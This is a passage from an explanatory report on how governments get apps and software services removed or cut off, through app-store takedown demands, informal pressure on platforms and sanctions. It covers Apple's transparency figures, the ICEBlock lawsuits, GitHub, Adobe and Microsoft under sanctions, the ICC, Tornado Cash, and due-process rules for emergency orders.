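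According to Apple's *App Removal Requests*, officials can argue that an app breaks the store's own policies instead of citing a law. Those policies are broad. Guideline 1.1.1, for example, prohibits "defamatory, discriminatory, or mean-spirited content". Apple then decides whether the app has broken the policies, and the removal looks like ordinary moderation.

The developer's best recourse depends on which route the officials took. If a regulator cited a law, Apple can't overrule the regulator, so the developer has to persuade the regulator or a local court. Apple described one such case in 2020, in which a developer fixed the problem and the agency approved the app's return. If Apple relied on its own guidelines, the agency has no order to withdraw, and the developer has to persuade Apple.

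Developers rarely get removed apps restored on appeal. Apple received 26,305 appeals against app removals of every kind in 2025 and restored 423 apps, or about 1.6%. Apple says most of these appeals concern fraud or illegality, so the rate is a poor guide to an honest developer's chances. In the European Union, developers can also use a formal complaints system. Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system* records 48 complaints in the year to July 2025, and Apple stood by its decision in 43 of them.

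### What the transparency figures count

Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* lists 2,045 apps that the company removed after government demands. Russia accounted for 1,213 of them, followed by Vietnam with 335, mainland China with 196, South Korea with 108, India with 54 and the United States with 39. The American removals were all ByteDance apps, which Apple took down temporarily under the TikTok law.

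China had the most removals in 2024, at 1,307, according to heise online's *Apple's App Store transparency report*. Of these, 1,131 were games without the licence that China requires. China's total fell to 196 in 2025, but this doesn't show that Chinese censorship eased, because the 2024 total without the games was only 176.

Apple publishes a separate data file listing the laws that governments cited. Apple doesn't name the apps, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a removed app offered gambling or news. Its report for the second half of 2021 also had columns for the demands it received, the demands it resisted, and the apps it reinstated after a successful appeal to a court or agency. The 2025 report gives only the number of apps removed, so readers can't work out how often Apple refuses.

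*Taken Down*, by the App Store monitoring group AppleCensorship, objects to counting apps instead of removals, because one app can be removed from 175 national stores. That matters less for government demands, which usually affect one store each. A more serious problem is that the figures for government demands omit ICEBlock, even though the attorney general publicly took credit for its removal. When a government gets an app removed under Apple's guidelines, the removal can be counted only in the total for all reasons, which was 166,899 apps in 2025.

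Google's figures are harder to use because Google counts requests across products that include Search and YouTube, in six-month periods. Its headline totals therefore don't show how many apps were removed from Google Play in each country.

### China's permits and blocked messengers

In August 2023, two weeks before China's rules on generative AI took effect, Apple removed more than 100 chatbot apps from its Chinese store. The maker of one of them, OpenCat, published Apple's removal notice. Apple explained that the app was associated with ChatGPT, which did not have the permits it needed to operate in China.

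OpenCat could do little about its removal. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, and the makers of small apps built on it could not get a permit on OpenAI's behalf. They could have switched to an approved Chinese model, but the first approvals for public chatbots came only at the end of the month. A rule about a model can therefore lead to the removal of many products whose developers do not control the model. Some later removals of AI apps targeted a single company, as when DeepSeek disappeared from app stores in Italy and South Korea.

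In April 2024 Apple removed WhatsApp and Threads from its Chinese App Store. It said the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had ordered the removal because of national security concerns. Signal and Telegram disappeared from the store at about the same time. China's internet filters already blocked these services, so the removals mainly affected people who used them through a VPN. Apple had removed many VPN apps from the same store in 2017.

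Apple said it had to follow the law in the countries where it operates, even when it disagreed. The regulator published no order explaining the danger, so outsiders could not assess whether removing four messaging apps was necessary.

### Russia's voting and VPN apps

Russia used threats as well as legal demands to get Apple and Google to remove an app called Smart Voting. Supporters of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny offered the app in September 2021 to tell people which candidate in their district had the best chance of beating the ruling party. A Russian court had already declared Navalny's organisation extremist, which gave officials a legal ground for demanding the app's removal. Officials also threatened to prosecute the companies' employees in Russia. Apple and Google removed the app on 17 September, the first day of voting.

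Most of the harm came from the timing, because a court ruling in the developers' favour a month later would have been too late for voters to use the app in that election.

Apple later removed another app made by Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation. The app randomly picked one of Vladimir Putin's three opponents for the user to vote for in the 2024 presidential election. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Apple reveals it bowed to Kremlin pressure to remove 190 apps* (2026) reports that the removals between 2022 and 2024 also included apps from the American-funded broadcaster Radio Liberty and about 98 VPN apps. Apple replied that it might no longer be able to run an App Store in Russia if it disobeyed Russian law, and that the US government had encouraged it to stay.

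That argument has some force, because if Apple left Russia, Russians would lose every app in the store, including the VPNs that Apple still carried. But Apple can use the same argument to justify almost any removal, and Russia's demands have kept growing. Apple removed seven apps there in 2022, 12 in 2023, 171 in 2024 and 1,213 in 2025. Meduza's *Apple removed 1,213 apps at Russia's internet regulator's request in 2025* (2026) adds that the investigative outlet iStories believes most of the latest removals were VPNs. Removing a VPN app also makes every other block in the country more effective. The regulator, Roskomnadzor, sent Google 801 demands in 2025.

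### The ICEBlock removal

The developer Joshua Aaron released ICEBlock, an iPhone app, in the spring of 2025. It let users mark where they had seen Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers and alerted other users nearby. After CNN covered the app in June, several officials criticised Aaron and talked of prosecuting him. On 24 September a gunman fired on an ICE office in Dallas, and officials said he had looked for apps that track ICE officers.

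Eight days later Bondi told Fox News that the department had contacted Apple "demanding they remove the ICEBlock app". Apple said it had acted on information from law enforcement about safety risks.

Aaron sued Bondi and other officials in Washington on 8 December. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Aaron v. Bondi* summarises the arguments. Aaron wants the court to stop officials from threatening app stores over ICEBlock and from threatening or prosecuting him. He says the threats led him to abandon an Android version, change his travel plans and switch to encrypted communications. The government replies that Apple may have had its own reasons for removing the app and that no official's statements amounted to a threat. In March 2026 it asked Judge Dabney Friedrich to dismiss the case, and it asked again after Aaron amended his complaint. She had not ruled by mid-November.

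A similar case in Chicago moved faster. Kassandra Rosado ran a Facebook group for sightings of ICE officers around the city, and Kreisau Group made Eyes Up, an app for sharing videos of ICE operations. In October 2025, Facebook removed Rosado's group and Apple removed Eyes Up. Apple had reviewed the app in August and found nothing wrong with it. After the removal, Apple told Kreisau that "information" from "law enforcement" showed the app violated guideline 1.1.1.

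On 17 April 2026 Judge Jorge Alonso found that Rosado and Kreisau would probably win. His *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, issued in May, barred the officials from taking any action, "formal or informal", to pressure Facebook to suppress Rosado's group. In August he refused to dismiss the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Rosado v. Bondi*. On 12 November the government agreed to a permanent injunction, according to *Federal officials agree to end censorship of Facebook group and app*, a statement from FIRE, the free speech group that represented the plaintiffs.

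### When a request becomes coercion

Officials may criticise an app and ask a store to drop it, but they may not use government power to force the store to do so. American courts have made this distinction since *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a case about a Rhode Island commission that had sent book distributors lists of titles it disliked and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions.

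The Supreme Court applied the rule in *NRA v. Vullo* in May 2024. Maria Vullo regulated insurers and banks in New York. The National Rifle Association, a gun rights group, alleged that after a school shooting in Florida, she told the insurance market Lloyd's she would be less interested in pursuing its unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. All nine justices agreed that, if the allegations were true, she had violated the First Amendment. A plaintiff has to show conduct that, in context, someone could reasonably understand as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech.

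Courts commonly consider four things, none of which is decisive by itself. The ICEBlock facts are mixed.

| What courts consider | Evidence of coercion | Evidence of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and tone | Bondi said she was "demanding" removal | She did not publicly say what would happen if Apple refused |
| Power over the recipient | The Justice Department can prosecute companies and was already suing Apple over competition | The department does not regulate the App Store |
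| The recipient's reaction | Apple removed an app it had carried for months on the day of the demand | Apple gave a safety reason of its own |
| Threatened consequences | Officials had talked of prosecuting Aaron | Those threats concerned the developer rather than Apple |

The last row is Aaron's weakest point. Lloyd's allegedly received a specific offer from its own regulator, while the threat to Apple has to be inferred from context. Alonso accepted that kind of inference in the Chicago case, pointing to Bondi's remark, just after she mentioned the app removals, that the government would not stop at arresting violent criminals in the streets. Goldman (2026), in *The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives*, calls the case a textbook example of censorship by pressure. That seems a little too confident, since the remark did not mention Apple, but a demand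 from the country's chief prosecutor carries some threat however she words it.

Friedrich doesn't have to follow Alonso. The safety argument is also stronger against ICEBlock, which shared officers' current locations, than against an archive of videos, so Apple could more plausibly have removed ICEBlock for its own reasons.

### Who can sue

Even a plaintiff who can prove coercion first needs standing, meaning an injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy, and this can be hard to establish. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month after *Vullo*, two states and five social media users sued, alleging that the Biden administration had pressed platforms to suppress posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that they lacked standing. The plaintiffs had not tied particular officials' pressure to particular decisions against them, and the platforms had started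 restricting similar posts before much of the pressure began. Because they sought an injunction, they also had to show that the harm was likely to recur.

The litigation later ended in a settlement. Particle News' *Federal consent decree bars three agencies from coercing major platforms* reports that the settlement bars three agencies for ten years from threatening platforms over protected speech, but covers only the plaintiffs' own posts on five named services.

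Aaron can connect his injury to the government far more easily than the *Murthy* plaintiffs could, because one official named one app and Apple removed it the same day. The *Amended Complaint* (2026), which the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) helped to bring, opens with Bondi's boast. A remedy is harder to get because Apple is not a defendant and has its own right to choose which apps to carry, so an order against the officials might not bring ICEBlock back. Goldman makes the same point about Eyes Up and concludes that the government had already won by keeping the app out of the store for months. Aaron's request for protection from prosecution doesn't depend on Apple, so that part of his case could survive even if the rest fails.

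Both suits benefited greatly from officials seeking publicity. If Bondi had phoned Apple and said nothing to Fox News, Aaron would have known only that Apple had heard from "law enforcement". Pressure from a more discreet official would be much harder to detect. President Trump condemned this kind of pressure on the day of his inauguration (Calvert, 2026, *Online Speech and Jawboning Hypocrisy*), but his own officials evidently still used it.

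### The case for asking informally

An informal request can still be better than a court order. If an app is stealing bank passwords, the police should be able to tell Apple within the hour, without waiting for a judge. Apple can then check the app, refuse if the police are wrong, or look for a smaller fix than removal. For instance, it might have asked ICEBlock's developer, Joshua Aaron, to delay showing each sighting by an hour, which would have made the app less useful to an attacker.

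An informal request to remove an app creates no new legal power. Later officials can copy a formal order against one messaging app when they want to act against another, but a phone call about a dangerous app leaves no order to copy. Banning all informal contact would also stop officials from sharing warnings that companies want to hear.

These advantages depend on the company feeling free to refuse. Informal pressure also makes a removal harder to challenge later. A formal order usually identifies its legal basis and the official who made it, and a court can compare the stated reasons with the evidence. In 2020, the Commerce Department's own memorandum helped TikTok defeat the ban. Aaron has no comparable document, and his lawyers may need the court's help to find out what officials told Apple. If he settles, as the Chicago plaintiffs effectively did, no appeals court will use his case to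 decide what future attorneys general may ask for.

Informal removals are not necessarily shorter than formal ones. The ByteDance apps returned to Apple's American store in less than four weeks, while Aaron was still waiting for a first ruling more than a year after Apple removed ICEBlock. Officials could put informal requests in writing and send the developer a copy, immediately in most cases and within days if the police need secrecy. This would keep most of the speed of an informal request and allow Apple to count these requests in its transparency report.

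## Sanctions that cut users off from software

In July 2019, programmers in Iran found that they could no longer open their private projects on GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site. GitHub had locked the projects to comply with American sanctions on Iran, which restrict services in general and don't name the site. No official had told it to do so. When a government sanctions a person, company or territory, each software company has to work out for itself which customers it may still serve. Many cut off more people than the law requires to avoid the risk of breaking it.

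### How a sanction reaches an account

Most American sanctions rest on IEEPA, the emergency law that Trump also used against TikTok in 2020, and are run by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). Some sanctions cover a territory, so an American company needs permission to provide almost any service to people there. Others cover the people and organisations on a Treasury blacklist. American companies must freeze any property they hold for someone on the list and stop dealing with them. The same applies to any business at least half owned by listed people. An email account or a cloud subscription is a service, so the company has to close it even if the officials who wrote the sanction never thought about software.

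OFAC enforces sanctions under strict liability, so it can fine a company that did not know it was breaking the rules. In 2019 Apple paid $466,912 for carrying the apps of a sanctioned Slovenian developer. Its screening software had failed to match "SIS DOO" in Apple's records with "SIS d.o.o." on the sanctions list. Microsoft paid OFAC almost $3 million in 2023 over 1,339 apparent violations, many of which involved resellers that had passed its software on to customers in Crimea and elsewhere. Deliberate violations are crimes punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, according to *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, an article on the news site JusticeInfo.

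Companies therefore screen their customers by comparing names with the blacklist and using IP addresses, billing details and phone numbers to guess where people live. These signals are crude. For example, a company can't tell from an IP address whether a user lives in Tehran or is a Canadian visiting her parents there.

The law also makes it much safer to close an account than to keep it. A company can owe a penalty for serving someone whom sanctions bar it from serving, while IEEPA protects it from lawsuits over what it does in good faith to comply. One customer's subscription rarely brings in enough to justify the risk or to cover a sanctions lawyer's fee for an hour.

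OFAC can reopen access by issuing licences. A specific licence covers one applicant, who has to explain the planned business to OFAC and wait for an answer. A general licence covers anyone who meets its terms, without an application, but the terms can be demanding. *General License No. 61* lets companies supply telecoms software and services to Venezuela, including to its government. Contracts with the Venezuelan government must follow the law of an American jurisdiction, suppliers must submit detailed reports, and nobody based in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba or North Korea may take part.

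Some general licences only allow time to end dealings with a sanctioned organisation. OFAC's *General License No. 36* (2026), dated 26 August, gave companies until 25 September to wind down their dealings with Autistici Inventati, an Italian collective that provides email and web hosting to activists. When the sanctioned organisation is itself an online service, as in this case, hosts and domain registries may have to drop it, and its American users may have to leave, since the ban generally covers services from a listed organisation as well as services to it.

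### GitHub in Iran, Syria and Crimea

In 2019 the United States had broad sanctions on Iran, Syria and Crimea. GitHub closed paid accounts there, along with private repositories (the folders that hold a project's code and its history), but people could still use public repositories.

GitHub treated public repositories differently from paid, private accounts because the sanctions had an exception for communication. A general licence called D-1 let American companies offer Iranians tools for personal communication over the internet, such as email and social networks, and GitHub argued that public repositories served this purpose. That argument is harder to make for a company's paid account containing private code, so the law probably did require most of the restrictions.

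The way GitHub imposed the restrictions is more open to criticism. Users got no warning, and some could not download code they had written themselves. Nat Friedman, then GitHub's chief executive, said that, as the company understood the law, it could not give advance notice. People could recover a private project by making it public, but this was little help to those whose code belonged to an employer. GitHub based the restrictions on location rather than nationality, and users it had flagged by mistake had to appeal with proof of where they lived.

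About 18 months later, in January 2021, GitHub's *Advancing developer freedom* announced a specific licence covering all its services in Iran, free and paid, public and private. The risk that Iranian programmers posed to American security had presumably not changed much in that time, but GitHub had lawyers and a reason to keep asking for a licence. A smaller competitor had to apply for its own licence or exclude Iranian users.

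Even a general licence does not guarantee that companies will offer the services it allows. The Center for Human Rights in Iran's *U.S. Government, Companies Can Do More to Promote Internet Freedom in Iran* (2021) urged companies to offer the services that D-1 already allowed, and asked the government to clarify the licence and set up approved payment channels. Iranians can't buy even a permitted app if no bank will process the payment. In September 2022, during the protests over the death of Mahsa Amini, the Treasury replaced D-1 with a broader licence, D-2, which GitHub (2022) welcomed. D-2 dropped the requirement that communication be personal, so companies no longer had to judge whether a chat was about work.

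GitHub kept its restrictions on Syria for longer, lifting them only after the United States relaxed its Syria rules in 2025. Syrian developers then also gained access to Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant. GitHub now promises to restrict users no more than the law requires and says it is still seeking licences for other sanctioned regions.

### Adobe in Venezuela

Adobe's case is a much clearer example of over-compliance. On 5 August 2019 President Trump signed Executive Order 13884, which blocked the property of Venezuela's government. In early October Adobe told its Venezuelan customers that it would deactivate all accounts in the country on 28 October. It would not refund unused subscriptions, because it believed the order forbade refunds too. Customers had about three weeks to download their files before Adobe deleted them.

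The US executive order on Venezuela did not cover private citizens, as Engadget's *Adobe is blocking Venezuelan users to comply with US Executive Order (update)* (2019) pointed out. The law firm Akin Gump, in *Trump Administration Imposes Broad Sanctions on the Government of Venezuela*, described the order as "not a full embargo". So Adobe could legally sell Photoshop to a graphic designer in Caracas who had no government clients, or refund her.

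Adobe's mistake is understandable. The order defined the government broadly. Winston & Strawn's *Unique Challenges for U.S. Companies After New Designation* (2019) reports that companies struggled to interpret the order's scope, so many asked OFAC for licences or guidance. Adobe had no easy way to tell which individual subscribers worked for a ministry. It left its enterprise accounts alone, probably because it knew who those customers were.

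Thacker (2019) reports in *Adobe to refund Venezuelan users affected by US sanctions* that within days Adobe found it could give refunds after all, and that it would keep Behance, its social network for artists, open in Venezuela. Adobe then obtained a licence to keep serving the whole country, according to Tom's Hardware's *Adobe Will Stay in Venezuela After All*. It reactivated the subscriptions and gave customers 90 days free.

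No government official had decided to cut off Venezuelan designers, so there was no decision to reverse. This is a weakness of using sanctions to stop software. A court can strike down an official's blocking order if it goes too far, but a customer who loses an account because a company is being cautious has no order to challenge. If OFAC had explained plainly how the sanctions applied to private subscribers, and software companies had trusted that explanation, the licence would probably have been unnecessary.

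### The prosecutor's email account

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people for war crimes and other atrocities. On 6 February 2025 President Trump signed an order allowing sanctions on its staff over its investigations of Israelis and Americans, and the US Treasury soon blacklisted its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May the Associated Press article *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (Quell, 2025) reported that Khan had lost his email account. It cited ICC staff, who said that Microsoft had cancelled the account and that Khan had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

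Microsoft (2025) disputed this, saying it had been in touch with the court throughout "the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official" and had never suspended its services to the ICC. Heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told reporters much the same. Neither statement identified who had disconnected Khan.

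In February 2026 British MPs questioned Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president. He told them it was "the ICC's decision to terminate and respond to that sanction, not Microsoft's", according to the transcript, the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). He compared the court to Parliament, whose own IT department controls members' email. Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence* reports that Microsoft later apologised to the committee for an inaccuracy in its evidence and asked it to correct the record. The company again said that it had been in contact with the court and had never suspended its services.

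The two versions of events differ less than the dispute suggests. Both sides agree that Khan lost his email account because of the sanctions and that his colleagues kept theirs. Either Microsoft or an ICC administrator could have switched off his account. Even if the court did it, it may not have had much choice, since an organisation that runs on Microsoft software has a strong reason to give up one mailbox to protect the rest. Over-compliance is also a less convincing explanation here than in Venezuela, because the law did forbid American companies to provide services to Khan.

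The Guardian's *Credit cards cancelled, Google accounts closed* (2026) describes similar trouble for the judges who were sanctioned later, who lost everyday services as well as their bank cards. By the end of 2025 the sanctions covered eleven of the court's officials, and staff had to guess what counted as a service to any of them.

### The court as a whole

On 9 October 2026, the United States blacklisted the ICC itself. It had already sanctioned 17 persons under the same order, according to *October 9, 2026* (Mr. Sanctions, 2026), a post on a sanctions blog. The court called the measure an "assault on the rule of law", according to AFP's *US sanctions on ICC* (2026). *US sanctions against the ICC* (Anderson, 2026) describes it as a six-month ultimatum to the court and its supporters.

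Before the listing, Benjamin Thorne, a criminal law scholar at the University of Reading, had predicted that court-wide sanctions would "bring things to a halt". The United States chose to avoid that, at least for software. OFAC's *International Criminal Court Designation and General Licenses* (2026) shows that the Treasury issued four general licences on the day of the listing, including one for telecommunications and enterprise software. Sputnik's *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026) reports that American firms may continue to supply, develop and maintain the court's business software, with no end date. Sputnik is a Russian state agency with reasons to be hostile to the ICC, but it was relaying a Dutch newspaper's report, and the licence's title is consistent with that report.

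The State Department told the Dutch paper that exemptions are common when they serve American economic and security interests. Some governments had warned Washington beforehand that sanctions on the court would hurt American companies too. The licence protects those companies' contract income and spares the court a sudden collapse, but the court's email and documents now depend on a permission that the Treasury can withdraw.

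DAWN (2026), an advocacy group that is suing over the sanctions, wants the EU to use its blocking statute, a law that forbids European companies to obey certain foreign sanctions. That could help keep a European bank from dropping the court, but it can do little about an American software company, which would still face prison terms and fines at home. Three of the court's judges are also suing to overturn their own listings and the executive order behind them, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*.

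### Nayara Energy

EU sanctions, like American ones, can cut users abroad off from software. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of Nayara Energy, which runs a refinery in western India with about 8% of the country's refining capacity. On 18 July 2025 the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara, and within days Microsoft had suspended its services to the company, including employees' Outlook email and Teams calls.

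On 28 July Nayara announced that it was suing Microsoft in the Delhi High Court. PTI's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025) reports Nayara's claim that it had lost access to its own data despite fully paid-up licences. In a statement quoted by S&P Global, Nayara blamed Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions. Nayara argued that neither Indian nor American law required the cutoff. It relied on India's arbitration law, which lets a court protect a party to a contract while an arbitrator decides the dispute.

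The court sent Microsoft formal notice of the case that day. Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the hearing, according to WorldECR (2025). The judge then closed the case, told Microsoft to deal with any further concerns and left Nayara free to return to court. The judge did not have to decide whether Microsoft had broken the contract or what the EU sanctions required, although Nayara described the outcome as a ruling in its favour.

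Microsoft told Rediff (2025) that it was still in discussions with the EU. It did not explain why it could serve Nayara on 30 July but not the week before. The EU may have reassured Microsoft privately, or Microsoft's lawyers may have changed their minds.

The law was unclear enough to support either explanation. EU sanctions apply to companies established in the EU and to business done even partly there, and Microsoft has large European subsidiaries. The sanctions forbid making "economic resources" available to a listed company. These include intangible assets that can be used to obtain money, goods or services, but whether a Teams subscription qualifies is debatable. Unlike OFAC, European authorities can't punish a company that did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that it was breaking the rules, but Microsoft knew about Nayara's listing. EU law also protects a company that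 withholds resources in good faith, unless the customer proves negligence, though a judge in Delhi might give that protection little weight.

The lawsuit probably helped, because Microsoft has a big business in India and a court order there would have subjected it to conflicting demands from two legal systems. Few customers have such leverage, and Khan had almost none because his sanctions came from Microsoft's own government. Restoring email did not solve Nayara's other problems. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) reports that the refinery had to cut output because it was running out of storage and shipowners wanted to end their contracts.

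### Looking for other suppliers

Both disputes made governments and institutions reconsider who supplies their software. During the cutoff, Nayara turned to the Indian company Rediff for email, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. In October 2025, the ICC confirmed that it would replace Microsoft Office with openDesk, an open-source package from a company that the German government set up. Scottish Legal News' *ICC to ditch Microsoft following US sanctions* describes the switch as pre-emptive, since the United States was already considering sanctions on the whole court.

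An office suite is easier to replace than the systems from other American companies on which the prosecutor's office keeps evidence. One of these is from Relativity, in Chicago, under a five-year contract worth $2.5 million. The Dutch government, which hosts the court, has been asking the court's suppliers not to go further than the sanctions require. That seems sensible, but it only works while suppliers can legally choose to keep serving the court.

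British MPs raised the same worry with Milward, noting that important public services run on American clouds. He offered Azure Local, a version of Microsoft's cloud that can run disconnected for a time, and a promise to defend government customers in American courts. Azure Local would give a customer time to move. The promise might help against a legally doubtful order, but a company can't use a contract to escape a valid sanction. The British government had been fairly relaxed when a member of the House of Lords raised the issue in 2025. Its reply, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025), noted that Microsoft had strongly denied blocking Khan.

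Open-source software gives more protection because the customer can keep running its copy after the supplier leaves. Moving to a different foreign cloud mostly changes which government could cut the customer off.

### Europe's ban on business software

Nayara had to argue about whether software counted as an economic resource. The EU's twelfth package of sanctions on Russia, from December 2023, had avoided that kind of doubt by naming the software it covered. It banned the supply of certain programs to the Russian government and to companies and other bodies established in Russia. The ban covered programs for running a business, such as those that handle accounts, stock or customer records, and programs for industrial design and manufacturing, such as those engineers use to draw parts and control machine tools.

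Suppliers had until 20 March 2024 to end existing contracts. That month Microsoft told Russian corporate customers that they would lose access to cloud products such as Power BI, which analyses business data. National authorities can permit sales for purposes such as humanitarian work and civilian telecoms networks. The EU also at first exempted the Russian subsidiaries of Western companies.

Listing the categories of software covered is a better way to write a sanction. A supplier can look up whether its product is on the list, and a private person in Russia who uses an ordinary word processor is clearly not covered. But officials have to keep the list up to date. For example, an AI model that can write a company's accounting program on request does much the same job as a listed product, yet might not fit any of the categories.

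### The ban on RT and Sputnik

Less than a week after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, banned the Russian state broadcaster Sputnik and the main European channels of its counterpart RT. Nobody in the EU may broadcast their content or help others to do so, and the ban expressly covers internet providers, video platforms and apps. The Council listed the broadcasters but not their web addresses, so providers had to work out which sites to block.

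No judge approved the ban beforehand. Under the Digital Services Act, even a four-week block requires a court order and two weeks for comments, but the Council could avoid both requirements by imposing a sanction.

In *RT France v. Council*, RT France asked the EU's General Court to annul the ban, arguing that only national media regulators could silence a broadcaster. The court ruled against the channel in July 2022. It held that the Council could use its foreign policy powers to impose the ban, and that separate national decisions would not have had the same immediate effect across the EU. RT France had received no hearing before the ban, but the court excused this because of the extreme urgency of the war. It added that the channel had not shown how a hearing could have changed the result.

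On free expression, the judges found that the ban had a clear legal basis and a legitimate aim, which was to protect public order and security from a propaganda campaign supporting the invasion. They examined examples of RT France's coverage and accepted that the channel was under Russian state control. They found that milder measures, such as warning banners or a ban on particular programmes, would not have worked as well against a channel that broadcast around the clock. They also stressed that the ban was temporary and that RT France could still make programmes and show them outside the EU.

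That last argument has become weaker over time. The Council has repeatedly renewed the "temporary" ban, which has now lasted for years, and has added more outlets. The freedom to broadcast in Africa also does little for a viewer in Lyon who wants to know what the Russian government is telling people. The court's reasoning about the emergency was stronger, at least for the first few weeks. An American president would have had more difficulty imposing such a ban under IEEPA, because the Berman Amendment protects news and other informational materials.

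### Code that nobody owns

In each of these cases, a company could close the account or block the channel. No company could do that for Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency "mixer" that pools deposits from many people so that outsiders can't easily link the money going in with the money coming out. OFAC blacklisted it in August 2022, saying that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used it to launder more than $7 billion.

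The core of Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts, programs that run automatically on the computers of a blockchain network. In 2020 its developers permanently gave up the ability to change or remove the most important ones. After the listing, the Tornado Cash website went down, and GitHub removed the project's code and suspended several developers' accounts. GitHub restored the code after OFAC explained that people could lawfully publish it. The contracts kept running throughout, and anyone, including the North Koreans, could still use them.

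Six Tornado Cash users sued over the sanctions. IEEPA lets the president block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest, so the courts had to decide whether the code was property. A trial judge gave "heightened deference" to OFAC's broad definition of the word and ruled for the government. The Fifth Circuit appeals court reversed that ruling in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* on 26 November 2024. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit rules OFAC cannot sanction Tornado Cash* explains that the panel owed OFAC no such deference because the Supreme Court had recently told judges to interpret statutes for themselves.

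The judges held that property must be something a person can own and keep others from using. Nobody can keep others from using the unchangeable contracts, not even the people who wrote them. 600 Camp's *What is "property"?* (2024) summarizes this reasoning. OFAC can still sanction contracts that an operator is able to update or disconnect. This distinction will influence how programmers design contracts, according to Bloomberg Law's *'Smart Contracts' Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* (2025). The Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list in March 2025. Prosecutors had more success against one of its developers, Roman Storm, whom a jury convicted that August of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business.

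The ruling binds federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and it doesn't apply straightforwardly to AI models. A downloaded copy of a model's weights is as hard for the developer to switch off as the software in that case. But each copy is on a computer that someone owns, and the owner can delete the copy or keep others from using it, so a court could more easily call it property. The developer may also keep some rights under the model's licence, which would give OFAC an argument if the developer were foreign and on its sanctions list.

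Even if OFAC won that argument, the practical problem would remain. Sanctions work by frightening companies that have something to lose, such as Adobe or Microsoft. If the Treasury blacklisted a foreign developer of open-weight models, American cloud firms would probably stop hosting its models within days, and download sites might remove the files. But someone who already had a copy on a laptop could keep using it, because there would be no account to close.

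## Notice, reasons and court review of emergency orders

The EU banned RT France before the channel could answer the case against it, and India's ministry heard TikTok's side only after blocking the app. Governments can have good reason to act first, because a warning may give someone time to move money, destroy evidence or carry out an attack. American and European courts generally accept this if the affected company gets a real chance to answer afterwards. They are more likely to object if officials delay that chance too long or reveal too little.

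### What courts weigh

The Fifth Amendment forbids the U.S. government to take anyone's property without "due process of law". The usual test of how much process is required comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a dispute over disability benefits. Officials had stopped Eldridge's payments after deciding that he was no longer disabled. The Supreme Court held that they did not have to give him an evidentiary hearing first.

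Under the *Mathews* test, judges consider how much the affected person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard, such as an earlier hearing, would reduce that risk. They weigh these factors against the government's interest, including the time and money the safeguard would require.

Eldridge lost partly because the decision rested on doctors' written reports, so a hearing was unlikely to improve it much. He could also have a full hearing later and collect back payments if he won. A suspended online service has no equivalent of back payments, because winning a later hearing won't bring back customers who have moved to a competitor.

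### How long the hearing can wait

In 1972 a dam holding coal waste collapsed near Buffalo Creek, West Virginia, killing 124 people and leaving 4,000 homeless. Congress later required federal officials to close a surface mine at once if an inspection showed that it was breaking the rules and immediately endangering the public. A trial judge struck down that power as too subjective, partly because one company had suffered significant losses from three closure orders that it later got overturned. The judge also thought officials should answer a closed mine's request for relief within 24 hours, instead of the five days Congress had allowed.

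In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed on both points. It thought the definition of danger was precise enough because an inspector had to ask whether a rational person would stay exposed to the hazard until the repair was done. A mine owner could request temporary relief immediately and go to court if officials refused. The closure order also lapsed after 30 days unless officials held a public hearing at or near the mine. The justices took the three overturned orders as evidence that the review worked, although the orders had already cost the company money. They added that a pattern of abuse might lead to a different result.

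The five-day deadline proved weaker in practice. ELR's *Mullins Coal Co. v. Clark* (1985), a case summary from an environmental law reporter, describes a company that asked for relief and got no answer in time. In January 1985 a trial court held that continuing with the agency's own procedure would be futile for the company. ELR also records that an appeals court ruled in March that a company must complete that procedure before suing. Officials have little reason to meet a deadline if missing it doesn't allow the company to sue.

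*Barry v. Barchi* (1979) concerned a much smaller suspension. New York officials suspended John Barchi's licence to train harness racing horses for 15 days after one of his horses tested positive for a drug following a race in June 1976. Barchi said he was innocent, and two lie-detector tests supported him. The U.S. Supreme Court held that officials could suspend him without first holding a full hearing, because the laboratory result gave them probable cause. But state law set no date for a hearing after the suspension began, and it gave officials up to 30 days after the hearing to decide. Barchi would quite likely have served his whole suspension before the state had to prove anything, and the justices saw no good reason for the delay. They held that the suspension violated due process.

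A short suspension can require a faster hearing than a long one. If an order lasts two weeks, a hearing in the third week comes too late to lift it.

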